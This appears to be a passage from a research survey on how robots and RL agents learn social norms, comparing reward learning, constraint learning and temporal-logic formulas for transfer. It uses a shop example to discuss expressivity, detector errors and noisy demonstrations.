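The second case study is closer to a social norm. On a five-by-five grid, the robot earns a reward of 100 for each time unit it spends in a green region, but it must return to a blue region at least once every 8 time units. Breaking this rule ends the run with a penalty of 800. The target task uses a seven-by-seven grid with two blue regions, and the robot must keep returning to the same one at least every 10 time units. The program located all the blue regions exactly and joined two copies of the source task's formula with "or" to cover the two regions in the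 target. With the copied values, the robot first exceeded a reward of 1,000 after 610 episodes instead of 1,540, but it did not reach the best policy any sooner.

Learning the rule took many violations. A run that obeys the rule in the source task lasts 25 time units, but 978 of the first 1,000 runs ended before time unit 20. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a robot could not learn not to shoplift this way in a real shop.

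An approximate norm may help a robot early in training but keep it from finding the best policy. In the first case study, the less informative formula required a stay of 4 time units instead of 5, and its yellow region was too large. The robot that used it did better than the five-state learner for the first 50,000 episodes, but only the five-state learner eventually found the best policy. The formula's automaton probably recorded the stay as complete one time unit too early, so the robot could not tell a finished stay from one that needed another time unit.

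### One formula from two floor plans

Chou, Ozay and Berenson's experiments come closer to testing a learned formula in a new environment. In one simulation, a robot must fetch a mug, visit a coffee machine and then reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The floor plans differ, and the researchers tell the program where everything is.

From one demonstration, the program learned to avoid the obstacles, visit the mug before the coffee machine, and reach both the coffee machine and the goal, but it did not learn that it had to reach the coffee machine before the goal. The best path on that floor plan was equally long with or without this requirement, so the demonstration was no evidence for it. On another floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine, although going straight to the goal first would have been shorter. With both demonstrations, the program found the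 intended formula on its second attempt, and Chou and colleagues used it to plan a correct path on a third floor plan.

In the same experiment, the formula learned from the single demonstration failed to transfer. On the other floor plan, a robot following it would visit the goal before the coffee machine, because the formula allows that order and the path is shorter. This mistake would not have shown up on the original floor plan, and reward learners have the same difficulty.

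One planned path on one new floor plan shows that transfer is possible, but not how often it succeeds or whether a reward function would have done worse. Chou and colleagues expect that it would, because IRL may fit peculiarities of the training environment and can struggle with multi-stage tasks. But they compared their method with TeLEx, which also learns formulas, so they did not test this expectation.

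### Policies that accept new formulas

A planner has to start again whenever the formula changes. Some researchers instead train one policy that takes the formula as an input, so that the agent can follow formulas it did not see in training. They call this zero-shot generalisation because the agent does no further learning before acting on a new formula.

LTL2Action (2021) is an early example. According to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), LTL2Action feeds the formula's structure into a neural network and updates the formula after every step by "progression", which rewrites it as whatever the agent still has to satisfy. The remaining formula serves the same purpose as the automaton's state. In the shop, (¬exit) W paid stays the same while the customer browses. When the customer pays, it becomes "true", and nothing more is required. If the customer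 leaves without paying, it becomes "false".

Other methods break a formula into subgoals and pursue them one at a time, which makes learning easier but can be short-sighted. For example, a shop might have one till that is 3 steps from the customer and 12 from the exit, and another that is 5 steps from the customer and 2 from the exit. An agent that considers only the subgoal of paying chooses the nearer till and walks 15 steps in all instead of 7. DeepLTL (2025) avoids this by giving the policy a whole sequence of steps taken from the automaton. The 2026 paper replaces these steps with short Boolean formulas, which describe more explicitly what each step requires. LTL-Transfer (2022) instead reuses skills that the agent learned while training on other formulas.

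The test formulas can be demanding. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) includes this one:

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))).

The agent must reach b without touching a, then d without touching c, then f without touching e. The paper takes some of its harder formulas from earlier work and adds eight with longer sequences and more things to avoid. It also varies the number of propositions and includes tasks that never end.

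In all this work, people write the formulas, so the tests measure whether an agent can carry out a formula it receives, not whether the formula states the right norm. An agent would carry out a mistaken formula, such as G F (roomClean ∨ dock) from CleaningWorld, just as well as a correct one. These policies do let a norm learner correct a formula without retraining the agent, for example if a shopkeeper's answer shows that (¬exit) U paid should have been (¬exit) W paid. That is useful only if the new formula resembles those the policy can already handle and the propositions keep the meaning they had in training.

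### Constraints without logic

An agent can also keep a norm separate from its task without using a formula. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, 2018) give the example of a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. They argue that learning a constraint shared by many tasks should help a robot generalise, and that in safety-critical settings a hard constraint is more useful than a penalty.

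*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extends IRL to learn such constraints. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The constraint function c(s, a) gives each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1, and the agent must keep the expected total within a limit.

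The learner knows the reward for each task and has demonstrations by an expert who respects the constraint. It then runs a game between two players. The policy player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The constraint player looks for the constraint that penalises this behaviour most, compared with the expert's. The constraint that emerges forbids rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't. For several tasks, numbered k, the game is

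max_c min_π max_λ Σ_k [J(π_E^k, r^k − λ^k c) − J(π^k, r^k − λ^k c)].

J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π. For task k, π_E^k is the expert's policy, π^k is the learner's, and r^k is the reward. All the tasks share the constraint c, but each has its own multiplier λ^k.

The separate multipliers deal with the problem of scale. Take the staff-only storeroom again, with a constraint that assigns a cost of 1 to entering it and a limit of zero. During training, the algorithm raises λ whenever the policy exceeds the limit:

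λ ← max{0, λ + η (J(π, c) − δ)},

where δ is the limit and η is the step size. If the short cut is worth 5 in the new task and η is 1, the robot enters the storeroom at first, and λ grows by 1 each round. Once λ exceeds 5, the robot stays out. The agent carries over what is forbidden and works out the size of the penalty afresh. It does have to break the constraint while it is working this out, so the training belongs in a simulator.

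Demonstrations of a single task tend to produce too strict a constraint. The learner's policy usually includes some random exploration, so it visits every place it can reach, and the constraint player gains by forbidding every place the expert did not visit. If all the demonstrators were buying bread, the constraint would forbid the flower stand as well as the storeroom. Kim and colleagues point out that such a constraint would generalise poorly to a new reward. Adding demonstrations by people buying flowers removes the prohibition on the flower stand, while the storeroom stays forbidden because nobody goes there on any errand.

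Identifying a constraint exactly can take many tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Each policy must come from a task where obeying the constraint reduces the expert's reward, and none may be a mixture of the others. For a shop with 20 locations and four moves, that means 80 policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong aim for realistic problems and try to guarantee safe behaviour instead. In simulations, they recovered the true constraint on some tasks when they considered only a narrow class of constraints. With neural networks, they matched the expert's safety and task performance, but the learned constraint was harder to interpret.

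The method also needs to know the reward for each task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) removes this requirement by restricting the agent to mixtures of behaviour that experts have demonstrated. It proves that this is safe and that IRL cannot guarantee safety. Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to replaying demonstrations may do very badly at a new task, since a robot that has only seen trips to the bread and the milk cannot reach the flowers by mixing them. They add that the negative result about IRL does not apply to their own method, because that method scales the constraint differently for each task.

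### Is it the logic or the separation?

These methods keep the norm apart from the task but contain no logic, so they help to show whether separation or logic improves transfer. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a separate constraint with building it into the reward. The second method, inverse reward correction, uses an ordinary reward-learning algorithm and avoids a difficult optimisation with three nested levels. The paper finds that this simpler method generalises less well. Both methods represent the norm as numbers, so logic cannot explain the difference.

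*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this less directly, stating that treating safety explicitly is essential for learned rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks. Separating safety from the task may not require very specialized methods, however. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a simplified method based on IRL matches or beats earlier constraint learners on a set of continuous-control benchmarks. The method still aims to take only the safety part from the expert and let the agent learn its new task separately.

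The shop makes it possible to vary the two properties independently:

| | Norm mixed with the task | Norm kept apart from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A reward learned from people buying bread | A constraint learned from people on many errands |
| Logic | ((¬exit) U paid) ∧ F exit | (¬exit) W paid |

A robot that has to stay in the shop and restock the shelves cannot obey the formula on the left, which requires it to pay and leave, but it can follow either entry on the right. Transfer to a new goal therefore depends on separating the norm from the task, and a formula that mixes them transfers no better than a reward that does so.

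Logic helps instead with rules that depend on past events. Kim and colleagues' constraint depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot express "no exit before payment" in the 20-location shop. Either the constraint or a reward could express this rule if the formula's automaton were used to track whether payment had occurred.

### When a constraint absorbs the environment

A norm learned separately from the task still depends on the environment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learners of this kind approximate the backward reachable tube rather than only the set of failures that the expert wants to avoid. The tube also contains every state from which failure has become unavoidable. A competent expert avoids these states too, so the demonstrations don't distinguish them from failures.

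Suppose an expert pushes a trolley that needs 2 metres to stop from full speed, and must not hit a glass display. The expert is never at full speed within 2 metres of the glass, so the learner infers a constraint that forbids this. A robot whose trolley can stop within 1 metre will then slow down earlier than it needs to. If the trolley needs 4 metres, a robot that checks only its next move could be at full speed 3 metres from the glass without breaking the constraint, and it would then be too late to stop.

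The paper compares this to learning a value function, which depends on the dynamics, instead of a reward function. The comparison is unfavourable to constraint learning, since transfer was one of the main reasons for learning rewards. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. If one trolley stops in 2 metres and another in 1 metre, this would forbid only full speed within 1 metre of the glass, which is closer to the real rule.

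Writing the constraint in logic would not prevent this. A program that fitted the threshold in "when at full speed, always stay at least b metres from the glass" to the same recordings would set b to about 2, a value that depends on the old trolley's brakes. The formula (¬exit) W paid avoids the problem because it contains no such value.

### Rules that belong to one shop

Scheutz and Little's learner provides the clearest evidence against transfer. It derived 278 obligations in a simulated supermarket, each of which applies to a single square, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that such low-level norms may not transfer easily to shops with other layouts.

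An explicit norm transfers only if it refers to things that the new environment also contains. "On this square, going north is obligatory" has a deontic operator, but it is as useless in another building as a table with one reward per location. Scheutz and Little give more general obligations that refer to things other shops also contain, such as baskets and payment. They suggest that an agent could reuse knowledge of how to get a basket in another shop, and that observing several shops might help it learn more abstract norms. They leave transfer between environments to future work, so even the general obligations have not been tested in a second shop.

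### What a fair comparison would need

Scheutz and Little wrote that they knew of no work directly comparing the learning performance of explicit norm learners with that of learners based on reinforcement learning. They compared their own learner with IRL in a single shop, measuring speed and violations but not transfer. The closest experiment to a transfer comparison is probably Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' lava grid, but they reported a result in the altered layout only for the learned reward.

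A fair experiment would give every learner the same demonstrations, the same propositions and the same information about the demonstrators' tasks. It would need at least four learners, chosen so that neighbouring rows differ in one respect:

| Learner | Form of the norm | Memory | Norm apart from task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | numbers | no | no |
| IRL that also learns an automaton | numbers | yes | no |
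| Constraint learner that also learns an automaton | numbers | yes | yes |
| Formula learner | logic | yes | yes |

The numerical learners would have to learn their automata from the demonstrations, because an automaton that a designer supplied with the states "not yet paid" and "paid" would already contain most of the norm.

The demonstrations should come from several shops, including some where the walls force everyone past the till. Each new shop would differ in one way: the floor plan, the slipperiness of the floor, the errand, the number of customers, or the reward for finishing quickly. In each, the quickest way to do the errand should break the norm. Otherwise an agent that has learned nothing about payment could still never break it.

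Experimenters should record how often the agent completes its errand and how often it refuses something the norm permits, as well as how often it violates the norm, because an agent could avoid leaving without paying by never leaving the shop. They should include some demonstrators who maximise a reward and some who follow a formula, since the first kind suits reward learners and the second suits formula learners. If one learner broke the norm in 10 per cent of shops and another in 20 per cent, the experimenters would need about 200 shops per learner to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5 per cent level. Testing all the learners in the same shops could reduce that number.

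If IRL with an automaton did as well as the formula learner on new floor plans, memory would explain the advantage over standard IRL. If it fell behind only when the errand or its reward changed, and the constraint learner did not, the explanation would be that the constraint learner separates the norm from the errand's reward. If the formula learner still beat the constraint learner, the remaining advantage would come from the use of logic. This seems most likely when demonstrations are scarce, because a preference for short formulas rules out many of the odd automata that would fit a handful of visits. The same preference could hurt when the real norm is long and full of exceptions, so the test should also include such norms.

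## What formulas cannot express and the vocabulary they depend on

A norm can transfer as a formula only if the logic can express it and the agent can tell when the formula's propositions are true in the new environment.

### What rewards and formulas can rank

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines and LTL. Each way ranks policies. A Markovian reward ranks them by their expected discounted total reward, and an LTL formula ranks them by their probability of satisfying it. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking the other can.

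Skalse and Abate (2024) apply a demanding test in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, requiring a reward to reproduce a task's whole ranking of policies. They point out that any deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markovian reward, so rewards would do much better if only the best policy mattered. They compare whole rankings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

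Markovian rewards cannot express some simple norms when the state omits relevant history. For example, a robot that meets two customers in an aisle, one after the other, may have to pass both on the same side, whether left or right. The formula (G ¬left) ∨ (G ¬right) expresses this norm. If the state records only which customer the robot is facing, a Markovian reward gives each side one value at each customer. The total for left-left plus the total for right-right then equals the total for left-right plus the total for right-left. If the first two totals are the highest possible, the other two must be as well, so the reward cannot make passing on the same side optimal in both cases without making switching sides optimal too.

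*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes a two-state puzzle of this kind and the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid. It also tests random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these sets had no suitable Markovian reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The problem therefore extends beyond contrived examples, although a random set of policies does not much resemble a social norm.

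A reward machine could handle the aisle by recording which side the robot chose first. But Subramani and colleagues also found a ranking that LTL can produce and reward machines cannot. An example in the shop would be a robot standing outside a storeroom that it can enter but never leave. At each step, it enters with probability α. The norm is G ¬storeroom, and the reward is 1 for each step outside, with a discount factor of 0.99.

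| α | Probability of satisfying the formula | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 99.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula's probability is 0 in the second row because a robot that runs forever will eventually enter, however small the risk at each step. A tiny change in α can change a discounted total only slightly, so no discounted reward can rank the first robot above the others while treating all the others as equally bad.

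This extra power is of doubtful use because a real robot always has some small chance of making a mistake. Over an endless run, every policy would score 0, and the formula could not distinguish a careful robot from a reckless one. A reward function can also produce this ranking if the reward is averaged over the infinite run instead of discounted, which gives the first robot 1 and the other two 0.

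Rewards can rank more than two policies, which a single formula cannot do. Suppose a robot either always helps customers, always ignores them or always insults them. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank the three policies in that order. A formula is either true or false of each policy, so it can at most divide them into two groups, such as helping in one and ignoring and insulting in the other.

### Limits that rewards and formulas share

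Some requirements are beyond both Markovian rewards and LTL:

| Requirement | Markovian reward | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both customers on the same side | no | yes |
| Rank helping above ignoring, and ignoring above insulting | yes | no |
| Obey the norm first, then do the task as well as possible | no | no |
| Comply with a probability of 0.95, with no credit for more | no | no |
| Never leave customers unable to get out | no | no |

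The third requirement is separating the norm from the task, as Arnold and colleagues proposed. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward can combine several objectives only by adding them with fixed weights. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 1,000 and doing the task better earns a reward of 1. The agent will then accept up to a 1 in 1,000 additional risk of a violation in order to do the task better. Raising the penalty lowers that limit but never to zero. In a known, finite environment, a large enough penalty can still make the right policy optimal, but how large it must be depends on the environment.

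The fourth requirement fails for a different reason. Subramani and colleagues show that if an objective scores individual runs and averages the scores, as both rewards and formulas do, its value must keep rising with the probability of success. Makarova and Abbas's constraint of "at least 0.85" therefore has to come from outside the formula.

The last requirement concerns what could happen. A robot that parks its trolley across the only aisle to the exit breaks this norm even if nobody tries to leave. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". LTL cannot express them because its formulas describe only what does happen. Computation tree logic, which also covers what might happen, can express many of them.

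A reward can encode the trolley norm for one known floor plan by penalising each bad parking place. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can encode such a requirement for every set of dynamics, unless the requirement doesn't really depend on them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also shows that some tasks have a suitable Markovian reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

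A designer could express the trolley norm in LTL by adding the proposition *exit reachable* and writing the norm as G exit reachable. This formula is short and works in any shop, but the difficult part of the norm has moved into the vocabulary, because the labelling function now has to search for a clear route to the exit at every step.

### Degrees of wrongness

When an agent must break a true-or-false formula, the formula gives it no reason to prefer a minor breach to a serious one. The violation cost does grade breaches, but only by duration, as Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge. This can lead an agent to make terrible choices.

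Suppose a robot must not touch customers, but only two routes are open. On the first, it brushes against a customer's coat for 20 time steps. On the second, it touches a customer for one time step but knocks them down the stairs. Both contacts begin immediately, and γ is 0.9.

| Measure | Brushing the coat | Knocking the customer down | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of G ¬contact | false | false | neither |
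| Violation cost | 8.8 | 1 | the stairs |
| Robustness of "force never exceeds 5 newtons" | −3, from a force of 8 | −195, from a force of 200 | the coat |
| Priority order: no injury, then no contact | breaks only the second norm | breaks both norms | the coat |

A second norm, G ¬injury, can correct the violation cost. With a weight of 1 on contact, any weight above about 7.8 on injury makes the robot choose the coat. But if the fall would come 30 steps later, discounting reduces its cost to about 4 per cent, and the injury weight has to exceed 206. Demonstrations are unlikely to reveal such a weight, because few demonstrators face the choice. The correction also requires a proposition for injury, which a learner with only *contact* in its vocabulary lacks.

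The robustness value from signal temporal logic gives the right answer here, but it doesn't account for duration. It is also unreliable for combining norms measured in different units. Suppose the robot must also stay below 60 decibels, and it is at 65 decibels while pressing on somebody with a force of 8 newtons. The robustness values are −5 for noise and −3 for force, and the formula's "and" takes the lower one. Pressing slightly less hard would therefore not improve the robot's score. In other units, the value for force could have been the lower one.

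Someone has to choose scales that make the two comparable. *Video2STL* fits the scales to recordings of successful movement. It also avoids setting thresholds at the most extreme recorded values. Because "always" takes the minimum over an interval, such a threshold can make the formula too sensitive to brief deviations.

A priority order needs no common unit for injury and contact, and no rate for trading one against the other. But it doesn't allow compromise, which is why Neufeld and colleagues relaxed their strict ordering of norms. Some priority orders also cannot be turned into a single score. If two risks can each vary continuously, every level of the first would need its own separate interval on the number line to hold all the levels of the second. There are uncountably many levels, but the line has room for only countably many separate intervals. Subramani and colleagues use orderings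 of this kind to show that some objectives cannot be expressed as a real-valued function of policies. Agents can still learn to follow such orderings, and Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for this, but standard reinforcement learning is not enough.

### Open-textured words

Subramani and colleagues' comparison gives LTL an advantage by assigning every possible transition its own proposition. A norm learner has a much smaller vocabulary, and many social norms use words that no fixed list of conditions can define. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in 1945. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later illustrated it with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car, and the people who wrote it may never have thought about either.

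In the shop, the norm might be "never be rude to customers", written as G ¬rude. An agent could carry this formula to any shop, but the formula leaves out almost all of the norm's content because it doesn't specify when *rude* is true, which is the hard part. A designer could define it as interrupting, standing too close or ignoring a greeting. However, interrupting a customer who is about to step on a wet floor is not rude, and a distance that is too close in a bookshop may be unavoidable in a crowded market.

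Defeasible rules can handle exceptions that people have already noticed, but new exceptions keep arising for an open-textured word, so its definition is never finished. "Reasonable" is even harder to define. Under a norm to wait a reasonable time before asking customers to leave, how long to wait depends on the reason for asking, how busy the shop is and what customers there expect.

An agent could use a classifier trained on people's judgments to decide what is rude. It would probably handle more cases than a list, but it is also a learned numerical function and may fail in unfamiliar places, just as a learned reward does. The shopkeeper can still read G ¬rude but can no longer tell from it what the robot will do. Kasenberg and colleagues similarly concede that learning propositions from raw sensor data may undermine the system's interpretability.

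A classifier may also give a probability of 0.6 that a remark is rude, either because the audio was unclear or because four people in ten would not mind the remark. Better microphones would help only in the first case. In both cases, LTL requires the remark to be labeled either rude or not rude.

### The right formula with the wrong detector

Even a clear proposition needs a reliable detector. Suppose a robot that runs errands has learned the correct norm, (¬exit) W paid. In its old shop, the till beeped when a card payment went through, so the robot detects *paid* by listening for a beep. In the new shop, the till also beeps when it declines a card. When the till declines the robot's card and beeps, the automaton moves to "paid", and the robot leaves with goods it hasn't paid for and records full compliance. Neither more planning nor a better formula would prevent the theft, because the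 error is in the detector.

Such errors are more serious because the automaton never leaves "paid", so one false signal at any point in the visit allows the robot to exit from then on. Suppose other tills trigger the detector by accident at 1 per cent of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during a visit of 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent would require a false signal at no more than about 1 step in 5,000. A designer could tell the robot to listen only when it is standing at the till, but then the robot would have to recognise tills.

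The damage depends on the norm. If the care robot mistakes a refusal for consent, its error lasts only until the patient's next signal, on average five steps later.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a real agent may lack a suitable set of propositions, but reply that IRL algorithms also tend to depend on features that someone has supplied. The reply is fair, since a reward weight on "has paid" would fail in the new shop for the same reason. A false reading does less damage to a Markovian reward on momentary features, because it affects only the step on which it occurs. But that reward cannot express the norm, and a reward machine that can express it would also keep the false payment in its state.

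Some labelling functions are inadequate even when every label is correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. The same condition applies to norms. A customer who pays and leaves produces *paid* and then *exit* whether the banknote is real or forged, so no formula over those two propositions can distinguish the two cases.

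### Acting on uncertain propositions

An agent can keep a probability for each state of the automaton instead of trusting every signal. Suppose the robot pays at about 1 step in 50, and its detector notices 95 per cent of payments but also fires at 1 per cent of other steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a signal means a real payment is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.66.

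The robot should therefore check its receipt before leaving.

Such calculations can go wrong if the errors are related. If a neighbouring till beeps ten times, the beeps are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a robot that treats them as independent will become almost certain that it has paid. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the problem as acting in a partly hidden environment. It reports that naive approaches have pitfalls, but that agents unsure which propositions are true can still benefit from the structure of a reward machine.

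Detector errors also affect learning, as in the recorded visit with the failed till sensor. Parac and colleagues' program, Prob-IRM, addresses this for reward machines. It estimates how likely each event is to have occurred, then searches for the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's length plus a penalty for each history it fails to explain. A machine of length 6 that fails to explain one doubtful history, with a penalty of 2, scores 8, so Prob-IRM chooses it over a machine of length 12 that explains every history.

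The program learns a new machine whenever the agent's experience no longer seems to fit the current one. In tests at several noise levels, it did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network as its memory. This suggests that a learner can cope with imperfect detectors. But the agent received a signal from the environment when it had reached its goal or failed for good. A newcomer watching shoppers would not have that information. People also chose the propositions, so the program did not have to invent its own vocabulary.

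### Getting propositions from images and language

Chou, Ozay and Berenson's method can learn a proposition only as a region in space, such as a box at certain coordinates, so what it learns in one shop doesn't apply in a shop with a different layout. To recognise a till there, the agent needs to know what tills look like or what people call them.

Matching words to an existing vocabulary can be easy. *GinSign* (2025) translates English into temporal logic, and one of its steps matches each phrase to a predicate on a fixed list. For example, "settles the bill" might match *paid*. A small language model achieved an F1 score of 100 per cent on this step in every domain tested, though it had only four to seven predicates to choose from. It also worked entirely with text, so the result doesn't show that a program can tell from camera images whether a predicate is true.

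*Vision-TL-Action* (2026) uses a neural network to generate a robot's movements from camera images and a temporal-logic formula. The paper checks whether the network's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of the image, goes to the objects named in the formula.

| Measure | Robot arm, without grounding | Robot arm, with grounding | Maze, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the right object gets more attention than its competitors | 0.231 | 0.341 | 0.815 |
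| How often one of the five most attended image patches is on the right object | 0.487 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Shift in attention when two objects swap places in the formula | 0.019 | 0.317 | 1.164 |

The last measure is the closest to a test of transfer, because it changes the formula but keeps the image the same. The network's attention shifts to the new object when the formula changes. On the robot arm, however, the right object gets more attention than its competitors only about a third of the time. Attention is also a weak substitute for detection, since a robot's network can attend to a till without detecting whether the payment went through.

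Detectors also have to keep working throughout a task. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's beliefs during a task are based on what the images show. Every model scored lower on this measure than on task accuracy, with gaps ranging from 6.3 percentage points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 14.1 for CLIP-ViL, an older system. A model can therefore reach the right answer without following what happens in the images.

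Grounding also got worse as tasks went on, falling by 22.4 points in a navigation test, which is a problem for an automaton that depends on every step. Models with better grounding coped better with conditions unlike those in their training. The correlation was 0.83 overall and 0.78 among models of similar size. Step-by-step grounding may therefore be a better guide than accuracy when choosing a detector for a new shop. The study reports only correlations, so it does not show that improving a model's grounding would make it more robust.

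None of these figures measures how often a norm's propositions are correct in a new environment, or how many violations the errors cause. A false-signal rate for *paid* in an unfamiliar shop would be more informative, especially because that rate must be about 1 in 5,000 for the 50-step visit.

*Video2STL* handles new settings more cautiously, by fitting a formula's numbers to recordings from the robot that will use it. It uses 70 per cent of the recordings for fitting and the rest for filtering the specifications. The formula's structure can therefore carry over to a robot with a different body, but the numbers that connect it to the world have to be fitted again. For the errand robot, the equivalent would be to record some lawful visits to the new shop and fit the detector for *paid* to them, so even a perfectly learned norm would need new data before the robot could safely use it there.

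## Noise, imperfect demonstrators and the cost of search

Even with a good vocabulary and reliable detectors, a learner can go wrong because the people it watches sometimes break the norm. Suppose customers obey "no exit before payment" on 95 per cent of visits, independently each time. The chance that all of 20 recorded visits comply is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. An exact learner accepts only formulas that fit every example, so it will reject the true norm almost two times in three. More recordings make this worse:

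| Chance that a visit complies | All of 5 comply | All of 20 comply | All of 100 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |

After rejecting the true norm, the learner looks for another formula that fits. Suppose the shopkeeper marked 20 visits as acceptable, not noticing that one customer forgot to pay, and marked a few thefts as unacceptable. It was raining during that customer's visit but not during the thefts. If *raining* is in the vocabulary, (¬exit ∨ raining) W paid fits every label. This false exception adds only two symbols to the norm and transfers as reliably as the rest of the formula, so a robot that learned it would treat leaving any shop without paying as acceptable when it rains.

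Without a convenient proposition like *raining*, the learner can describe the slip step by step. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, point out that some formula always fits the labels perfectly, as long as no recording has both labels. The formula describes the first step at which each acceptable recording differs from each unacceptable one, and joins these descriptions with "and" and "or". Its length is on the order of the square of the number of recordings times the length of the longest recording. For 40 recordings of 50 steps, that is around 80,000 symbols, and the formula would be useless in a new shop.

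Learners given only demonstrations that are meant to be lawful have the same problem. Roy and colleagues' method requires the formula to accept every demonstration, so if one demonstration includes a theft, the formula must permit theft in at least one case.

### Allowing some misclassified examples

Gaglione and colleagues address this by looking for the shortest formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the examples. For each formula length, starting from 1, their program writes a large set of true-or-false constraints. The solver must satisfy the hard constraints, which ensure that the symbols form a proper formula and that the program evaluates it correctly on every recording. The soft constraints require the formula to classify each recording correctly, and the solver breaks as few of these as possible. This kind of problem is called MaxSAT. If the best formula of that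 length still misclassifies too many examples, the program tries formulas one symbol longer.

They tested this on 148 sets of 12 to 1,000 recordings, generated from common LTL patterns. They then randomly flipped up to 5 per cent of the labels in each set and ran the programs again, with a limit of 15 minutes per run.

| Learner | Timeouts, clean labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Average formula size, clean | Average formula size, noisy |
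|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 | 124 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| MaxSAT, 5% errors allowed | 27 | 87 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxSAT, 10% errors allowed | 26 | 40 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The exact learner usually ran out of time on noisy labels, and when it finished, its formulas tended to be longer. Allowing a 10 per cent error rate prevented most of these timeouts. However, the results measure running time and formula length, not how often the program recovered the formula that generated the recordings. The original formula always met a 5 per cent limit, yet 87 runs with that limit still timed out. The 10 per cent limit probably helped by letting the program stop at shorter formulas, which were not necessarily correct.

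A learner that tolerates errors can miss real exceptions. If a fire alarm rang during 4 of 100 visits and those customers rightly left without paying, a learner that allows 5 per cent errors can treat all four as mistakes and return the norm without the exception. It can also miss rare violations. With 99 lawful visits and one theft, the formula "always true", which accepts every visit, is wrong only once. In a second program, which builds a decision tree of short formulas, Gaglione and colleagues correct such imbalances by giving the acceptable and unacceptable examples half the total weight each. The single theft then counts as much as all 99 lawful visits, so a wrong label on it would be very damaging.

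The decision trees also become harder to read. In its most permissive setting, the second program timed out on only 38 of the noisy sets, but its trees were equivalent to formulas of average size 57.

The allowance also has to exceed the average rate of slips. With a 5 per cent slip rate and 20 visits, allowing one violation keeps the true norm with probability 0.74, and allowing two raises this to 0.92.

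### Noise terms and margins

A Bayesian learner avoids a fixed cut-off by treating violations of a norm as improbable instead of impossible. In the café example, one violation lowered the norm's posterior without eliminating it. In Shah and colleagues' model, one violation cancels four compliant demonstrations, so a formula gains support only if people satisfy it more than 80 per cent of the time. A norm that people obey 95 per cent of the time meets that threshold, but so does the false fork-before-spoon rule, which 94 per cent of the dinner-table demonstrations happened to satisfy. No setting of the noise term can reliably keep the norm and reject the false rule when people follow both at nearly the same rate.

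When a norm concerns a measured quantity, the learner can also accept near misses. Suppose people generally keep at least half a metre apart, but one recording shows a distance of 0.45 metres. A learner that must fit every recording lowers the threshold to 0.45, but one with a margin of 0.1 metres can keep it at 0.5, because the recording misses by only 0.05 metres (a robustness of −0.05). This margin doesn't help if someone stumbles and ends up 0.1 metres from another person, and a larger one would also excuse deliberate crowding. Margins don't help with the shop norm, because *paid* is either true or false.

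Gaglione and colleagues compared their programs only with other formula learners, so their results do not show how the same noise would affect inverse reinforcement learning, but a small calculation suggests what to expect. Many reward learners assume a Boltzmann demonstrator, who chooses between two actions with odds of exp(β × the difference in their values). Suppose the learner can tell whether a customer has paid, and compares leaving now with going to the till first. If 1 customer in 20 leaves without paying, the estimated difference in favour of paying is ln 19 / β, or about 2.9/β. If 2 in 20 do, it falls to ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β.

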